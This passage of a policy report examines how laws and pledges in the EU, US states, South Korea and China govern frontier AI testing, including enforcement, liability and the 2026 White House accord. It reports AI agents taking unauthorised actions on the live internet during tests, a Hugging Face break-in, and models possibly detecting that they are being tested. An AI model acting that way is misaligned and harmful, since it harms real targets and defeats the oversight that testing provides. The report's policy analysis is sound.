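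Independent testers made similar mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testing organisations, one of them UK AISI, found further cases. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, describes 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges and 19 instances in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, but the institute said that they had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. It could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

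California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, he alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", though he may not have meant that all of them happened during tests.

The early testing agreements focused on giving testers access to models. The 2026 incidents show that testers also need secure facilities and a way to stop an agent quickly, and that they should have a duty to warn anyone it reaches. In October, UK AISI published an account of its security changes and acknowledged that work remained.

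Isolating an agent from the internet prevents it from reaching real people, but the agent may infer from the missing connection that it is in a test. Testers can build a convincing imitation of the outside world, as UK AISI tried to do for Astra, but this takes time and money, and a capable model may still notice the difference.

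## What do binding AI laws require, and what have they changed so far?

Binding AI laws mostly require a developer to assess its own models, document how it does so, and tell a regulator when something goes badly wrong. No law in force clearly requires an independent evaluator to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. The European Union's law comes closest. The European Commission can now order a model off the EU market, but by early December 2026 it had only sent developers questions.

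### The EU AI Act's duties

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society in the EU.

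A developer first has to work out whether its model is in this group. The Act presumes that it is if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would exceed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

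The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive long before a release. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission will keep a public list of models that pose systemic risk.

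Article 55 of the Act then imposes four duties:

- The developer must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise while it is developing the model.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
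- It must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify what a state-of-the-art evaluation involves. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

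Signatories agree to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance, in measurable terms, how much risk they will accept, and release a model only if every risk is below that level. Each company still sets the level itself, as under the Seoul commitments, but it cannot quietly raise it just before a launch. The company also sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

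The Code is more demanding than the Act on outside evaluation. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. In practice this usually means an earlier model of their own, because signatories rarely know enough about other developers' models. The second applies if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. Few organisations can test for biological weapons or loss of control, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

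Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. A signatory can cite the Code to show that it complies, but Meta, which did not sign, has to show in some other way that its methods satisfy Article 55. The Commission has said it may treat non-signatories more strictly. Meta could in principle comply without hiring an outside evaluator if it persuaded the Commission that its own tests were good enough.

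### What can the Commission do to a developer?

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to a recital in the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, independent experts may carry out evaluations for the AI Office, and the authorities may restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

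The €15 million figure matters only to developers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, or about eleven days' turnover. If it thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty is €60 million, or roughly one day's turnover. In the two-developer game, that might not outweigh the gain from launching a month before a rival. Losing the European market would cost far more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the better deterrent, if developers believe the Commission would use it.

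### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests by 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

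The first of the two sets went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The second concerned safety and security, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. According to the consultancy Nemko Digital, it covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A regulator learns more by asking what happened to the recommendations than by asking only whether an external evaluator was involved.

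The "Simple request for information" is binding, though its title makes it sound optional. The European Commission's *Article 91* reproduces the provision that developers of general-purpose models "shall supply the information requested", with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission's tone hardened in September. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

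According to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission had by 9 October demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks by their AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. On 6 November, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Office also asked both companies how many incidents there were, where the incidents affected the EU, how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

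In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine, a corrective order or a withdrawal under these rules.

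### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The companies' best argument is that the agents escaped during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

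But Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the clause, which would have little purpose if the law covered nothing before release. The exemption is also harder to claim for a test of a model already on sale in Europe. The Commission has declined to say which versions are available there, so outsiders can't easily tell how much this limits the exemption.

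The AI Act may also apply to some models used only inside the company that developed them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that used an unreleased frontier model for its own research might therefore come under the Act, though a short experiment might not.

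Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to argue that an escaped test model was a product. If the courts rejected this approach, Europe's law, like a voluntary promise to test models before deployment, would not cover harm caused by the tests themselves.

### American states, South Korea and China

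California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

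New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

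Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, which goes further than California's requirements. As with certification in the chemical industry, the audits may achieve little if a developer's procedures are weak.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to report on this to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is negligible for a company spending billions of dollars on computing, so any effect will have to come from concern for reputation or the ministry's power to order corrections.

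China regulates AI through a series of narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, are the most relevant to testing. A company must complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard sets the pass marks. For instance, the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials can test the service themselves before accepting the registration.

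This looks more like a licensing system than anything in Europe or the United States, but the tests mostly concern a chatbot's output, including whether it contradicts the state's political values. A model could pass them and still be able to break into a company's network. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

| Law | Who tests? | Before or after release? | Who may block a release? | Penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
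|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer; outside evaluators too for Code signatories, with exceptions; the Commission if it chooses | Both | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests; no fines announced |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Report due at release | Nobody under this law | Up to $1 million per violation | No fine known; the state has sued OpenAI |
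| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Safety framework and reports | Nobody under this law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer; outside auditor checks compliance | Audits every year | No approval needed | Civil penalties | None; audits begin in 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developer | Throughout the system's life | The ministry can order corrections but does not approve releases | Up to 30 million won | Fines suspended for at least a year |
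| China's generative AI rules | Developer or a firm it hires; officials may also test | Before public launch | The internet regulator, by refusing registration | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Hundreds of services registered |

### Is an independent test before release compulsory anywhere?

No law in force clearly requires outside testing of a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. China requires a check before launch, but it mainly covers content. The American state laws and South Korea's law let the developer choose the tester.

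It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act requires external testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. But Article 55's clauses on evaluation and adversarial testing do not mention external testers. A recital says developers may test "as appropriate" through internal or independent external testing, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties. The explicit requirement for external testing is in the Code, with its two exceptions.

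Virkkunen may still prove right. If most leading developers use outside evaluators to comply with the Code, the Commission can argue that outside evaluation is now part of the state of the art, and that a company without it does not comply with Article 55. No court has ruled on this. A test case would arise if a developer that had not signed the Code released a model after only internal testing.

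### What have companies done differently?

Binding laws have most clearly changed what companies write and report. For example, the Future of Life Institute links fuller safety frameworks to legal deadlines. The law had less effect at first on disclosure of training data. More than 30 companies still had no published summary a year after the duty began, though some may have been relying on the extra time for older models. The AI Office has now sent letters requiring these companies to produce the summaries or explain why they haven't. No signatory of the Seoul commitments could have required that of Mistral or Zhipu.

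Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that developers are also reporting incidents to the EU, but she said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they don't know about, so the value of a reporting duty depends on how well they monitor their agents.

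In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a developer's model. These channels could fill part of the gap in incident reporting, especially when a company's staff know about an incident that their managers would prefer not to report.

Evidence that a testing law has delayed a frontier model is much weaker. Companies have held products back from Europe, but usually because of other laws. Apple postponed several AI features there in 2024 and blamed EU competition rules, while Meta withheld some models that year during a dispute about personal data. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, without an order from any regulator. A delay to meet the AI Act's testing duties might never become public, because the company could describe it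 as ordinary launch preparation.

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it to, according to Agence Europe. The outlet also reports that Virkkunen said access would become mandatory, where necessary, from August 2026. Anthropic may have acted partly because that date was approaching, so it is hard to credit the offer to either the law or goodwill alone.

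### Cost, paperwork and investment

Critics say such laws cost too much, an objection that is most serious for a challenger that has just crossed the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, but 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The costs OpenAI complained of came from tightening security after its own incidents, and a careful company might have to tighten security after such incidents even without a law.

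The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delay was tied to the readiness of technical standards and did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

A different complaint is that the laws produce paperwork without making anyone safer. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter, also supported by Stuart Russell, that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the letter proposes that the EU build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Good evidence supports this complaint. Most safety frameworks did poorly in SaferAI's assessment, and a law that requires a framework without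 setting a standard for it can leave its quality unchanged.

The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate from Oxford. So far it has mostly read developers' answers, but its planned test environments should help.

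Paperwork still has some value. A false statement to the Commission can lead to a fine, whereas a false or careless statement in a voluntary report may have no consequences. Investigators can also compare written answers with later evidence from an employee or an outside test. Whether this makes models safer depends on the Commission following up on the answers, and after four months it is too soon to judge that.

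The third objection is that strict rules drive investment elsewhere. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, who supports a single American standard, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws could make the country fall behind China. Europe attracts far less AI investment than the United States, but it also did before the AI Act existed. Britain, which has no comparable law, lags far behind too. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained in California since SB 53 took effect. These facts give little support to the claim that frontier rules have driven investment away, although they can't show how many smaller companies chose not to start or expand in Europe.

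Enforcement also carries political risk. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase tension with the United States. The Commission might hesitate for political reasons to withdraw an American model, which would weaken its best deterrent.

### Will Congress pass a federal law?

The most developed federal proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its rules for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every six months, licensed independent auditors with full access to a developer's records, staff and systems would check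 whether it was following its safety plan. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to disclose which risks it had assessed, what it found and what it did in response. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI acting without meaningful human oversight. It would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. The draft's duties are stronger than those in any American state law in force, but the auditors would examine the developer's compliance, and the developer could still choose who tested the model.

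Obernolte and Trahan then divided the package into separate bills. The frontier rules, including the audits and transparency reports, became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist called it the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted it would satisfy either safety advocates or the companies. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

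The main dispute is over pre-emption, by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. According to Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed its pre-emption clause (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told MeriTalk that states had been a backstop while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake".

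Earlier attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws had failed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the order had not been fully carried out by May 2026. The administration was also considering a system of government clearance before release that spring, but federal testing still depends on developers' agreement.

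The November elections changed the bargaining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models. It would also let California keep any stricter rules, which the June draft would have replaced. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

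A minority of senators can block a bill by filibuster, and overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. If all 56 Democrats supported the bill, it would need only four Republicans. According to Wiblin, overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if all 56 Democratic senators and 259 Democratic representatives voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that a bill able to survive a veto might have to be too weak to help much.

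Wiblin expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, and from funding CAISI through spending bills that a president can't easily veto. Congress can also require company staff to answer questions under oath. None of these steps would require companies to test a model before release, though legislators could learn from them what such a requirement should cover.

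If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The state laws remain in force until Congress passes a law that overrides them, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

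## How can a voluntary promise acquire legal force?

A voluntary promise can become enforceable in several ways. A legislature can write it into a statute, a government can make it a condition of a contract, a consumer protection agency can treat a breach as deception, or a court can use the promise in a negligence case as evidence of what a careful company does. Statutes and negligence law can also reach companies that never made the promise, while deception law applies only to companies that made a misleading claim, and a contract only to those that signed it.

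### From company policy to statute

Safety rules often start as company practice. Wildeford gives the example of early aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their trade associations and regulators later built on those standards. He argues that a voluntary trial gives legislators evidence that a rule is workable before they impose it on everyone.

The safety framework went from company policy to statute in a little over two years, and its terms changed along the way:

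| Text | Publication | When must the developer stop? | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | The company's choice | When its models outpace its safeguards | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Promised by the next summit | When it cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Criticism |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risks | No release unless every risk is below the level it has set | Harder to show compliance with the AI Act, which carries fines |
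| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Required, with some redactions allowed | Only if its own framework says so | Up to $1 million per violation |

Companies agreed at Seoul to publish a framework, and SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

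California's SB 53 leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop. The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they write, so a developer has to pause only if its framework includes a commitment to do so. This gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. They can also keep stricter promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy.

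Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. SB 53 fits this description fairly well. The EU Code fits it less well because independent experts drafted it and a regulator reads the result, though each company still chooses its own level of acceptable risk.

### Breaking a promise as deception

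Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this section and has used the same test for deception since 1983. It must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or buy (FTC, 2016). The FTC's 1983 policy statement lists failure to perform promised services as an example of deception. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured (Fair, 2019).

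Suppose a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested. A bank that chose the developer for its safety record could easily show that the false statement mattered. It would be harder to show that it mattered to a student who uses the chatbot for homework and has never heard of the promise. Vague wording also protects the developer. If it promised outside testing only "as appropriate", the FTC would have to prove that testing was appropriate and that customers understood the promise that way.

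The FTC's 2012 case against Google involved an industry code. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block a tracking cookie but, according to the FTC, placed the cookie anyway. Google had also said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members must follow a code on disclosing how they collect data. According to JD Supra, the allegation about the code rested on an earlier settlement over Google Buzz, a social network, in which Google had agreed not to misrepresent its compliance with such programmes.

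The earlier settlement mattered because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order, and if the company breaks that order, it can seek penalties such as the $22.5 million Google paid in 2012. An AI developer that broke a safety promise for the first time would more likely face an order and years of supervision than a large fine.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case may show how courts treat general claims that an AI product is safe, although it doesn't concern a promise to test for dangerous capabilities.

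### Industry practice and negligence

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on work by the legal scholars van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, points out that a voluntary practice can therefore become a legal standard once experts endorse it and it is common in the industry, even if some companies don't follow it. If most developers have outsiders test their models for biological weapons capability, the victim of a biological attack could argue that a developer that skipped this testing was careless, whether or not it had promised to do it.

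A company can be negligent even if it follows common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned the crews about. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these two tugs liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In a later case, he suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Testing that costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point prevents an expected loss of $10 million. By this reasoning, a developer that skipped the test would be negligent even if all its rivals had skipped it too.

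Negligence law has serious limits as a way to enforce testing. It applies only after someone has been hurt, and the victim must show that the missing test would probably have prevented the injury. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that liability could restrain developers but current law is inadequate.

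The Hugging Face break-in has already led to a class action against OpenAI in California. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the claimants rely on a state law against computer fraud and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the court agrees, future claimants will find it easier to hold a developer responsible for what its agents do. Duball also reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering.

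### Promises as conditions of purchase

A government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer agrees in the contract to have it tested. If the developer breaks the agreement, the government can cancel the contract or claim damages. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

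The Pentagon made cybersecurity guidelines binding by writing them into its suppliers' contracts. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with such terms in federal contracts. Contracts can also regulate the behaviour of AI models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality when they buy language models. Similar terms could require outside tests for dangerous capabilities.

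OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules includes a "procurement gate" of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the gate, like the blueprint's audits and risk evaluations, depends on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. An agency can't sensibly require a model to pass a test before buying it until someone has decided which test to use and what counts as passing. The threat of losing government sales is also weaker against a developer that earns little from them. And a contract for one version of a model may not cover the version sold to the public.

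### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented it as evidence of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

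- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

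Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as independent, what methods an auditor should use, or what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Companies can choose their own auditors and don't have to publish the results. The Cato Institute, which likes the flexibility, asks who would decide whether controls are "robust" and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from government action. It worries that such gaps let officials punish companies with little justification, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

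All four legal routes could apply to the accord. Consumer protection law is the quickest because it needs no new statute. The FTC would have a fairly simple case if a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, but a complaint that the controls weren't "robust" would be much harder to prove. Courts could eventually treat the four layers as the normal practice of a careful developer, which would also affect companies that didn't sign. Cato notes that this would take time and litigation. Agencies could put the same duties into contracts with the signatories.

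Codification is the only route the accord mentions: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Congress could use the FRONTIER Act as a draft, because it shares many of the accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statute could also protect the companies from antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring warns that their agreement to meet regularly to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

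### What has happened since September?

The administration met the signatories on 3 December and announced the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. These dates make a broken promise easier to identify, but a company that promised only to aim for a review has not clearly lied if the review is late. The announced milestones do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

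Federal investigators were already examining the companies' earlier conduct. On 14 October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas are legally binding demands for documents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to question senior executives. By comparing marketing with internal records, investigators could find out whether a company told the public something its staff knew was untrue. But the inquiry concerns possible breaches of consumer law in general, and nobody has yet had time to miss the accord's deadlines.

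The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm if an agent they instruct in a cybersecurity test hacks someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up on 4 October. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Force's report is due around the start of February 2027. The Justice Department has its own task force, which will develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

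Incident reporting may be the first part of this arrangement to become compulsory. Curi describes an "industry-wide mandate" that the Force announced in early October, requiring companies to immediately notify those affected and repair the damage. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on 17 October the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, so the earlier announcement's legal basis is doubtful. The Force's head, Jay Clayton, was clearer about responsibility. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites.

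### Do pledges delay legislation?

Critics argue that pledges let politicians appear to have dealt with a problem, which reduces the pressure for a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating soft law as permanent could produce a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability. Companies sometimes offer a pledge as an alternative to regulation. In its August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

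Online advertising followed the pattern that critics fear, in which a voluntary code does not lead to a law. In 2000 the FTC praised the Network Advertising Initiative's new code but still asked Congress for a privacy law. A year later, under a new chairman, it dropped the request, and Congress passed no general privacy law over the next two decades. The code may have made a law seem less urgent, though members of Congress also disagreed about issues such as whether a federal law should override state laws.

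Safety frameworks are the best counterexample, because California used the companies' existing promises as a starting point for legislation. The White House commitments of 2023 had a more mixed result. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced them alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The pledges led to a binding rule three months later, when the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after about 15 months, and Congress never passed the legislation.

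The 2026 accord looks more like a substitute for law. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball calls the accord a stopgap. An executive order from June had already set up voluntary government review of unreleased models for up to 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Congress was deadlocked before anyone signed the accord, so the accord didn't cause the deadlock, though it could prolong it. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

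Nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without a pledge, but some signs help to show whether the pledge is a first step toward law or a substitute for it. A pledge meant to lead to law should specify a date or event that triggers legislation, which the phrase "over time" does not do. It should also produce evidence that legislators can use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the administration had not released its framework for reviewing frontier models while Congress was working on its own rules. Unpublished audits under the accord would also keep useful evidence from legislators.

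The signatories' lobbying may be the best evidence of whether the accord helps or hinders legislation. If they support the audit duty in the FRONTIER Act, the accord will have made legislation easier. If they cite the accord as a reason to vote against it, the critics will have a strong case.

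## How far do rules lag behind AI, and how can the lag be measured?

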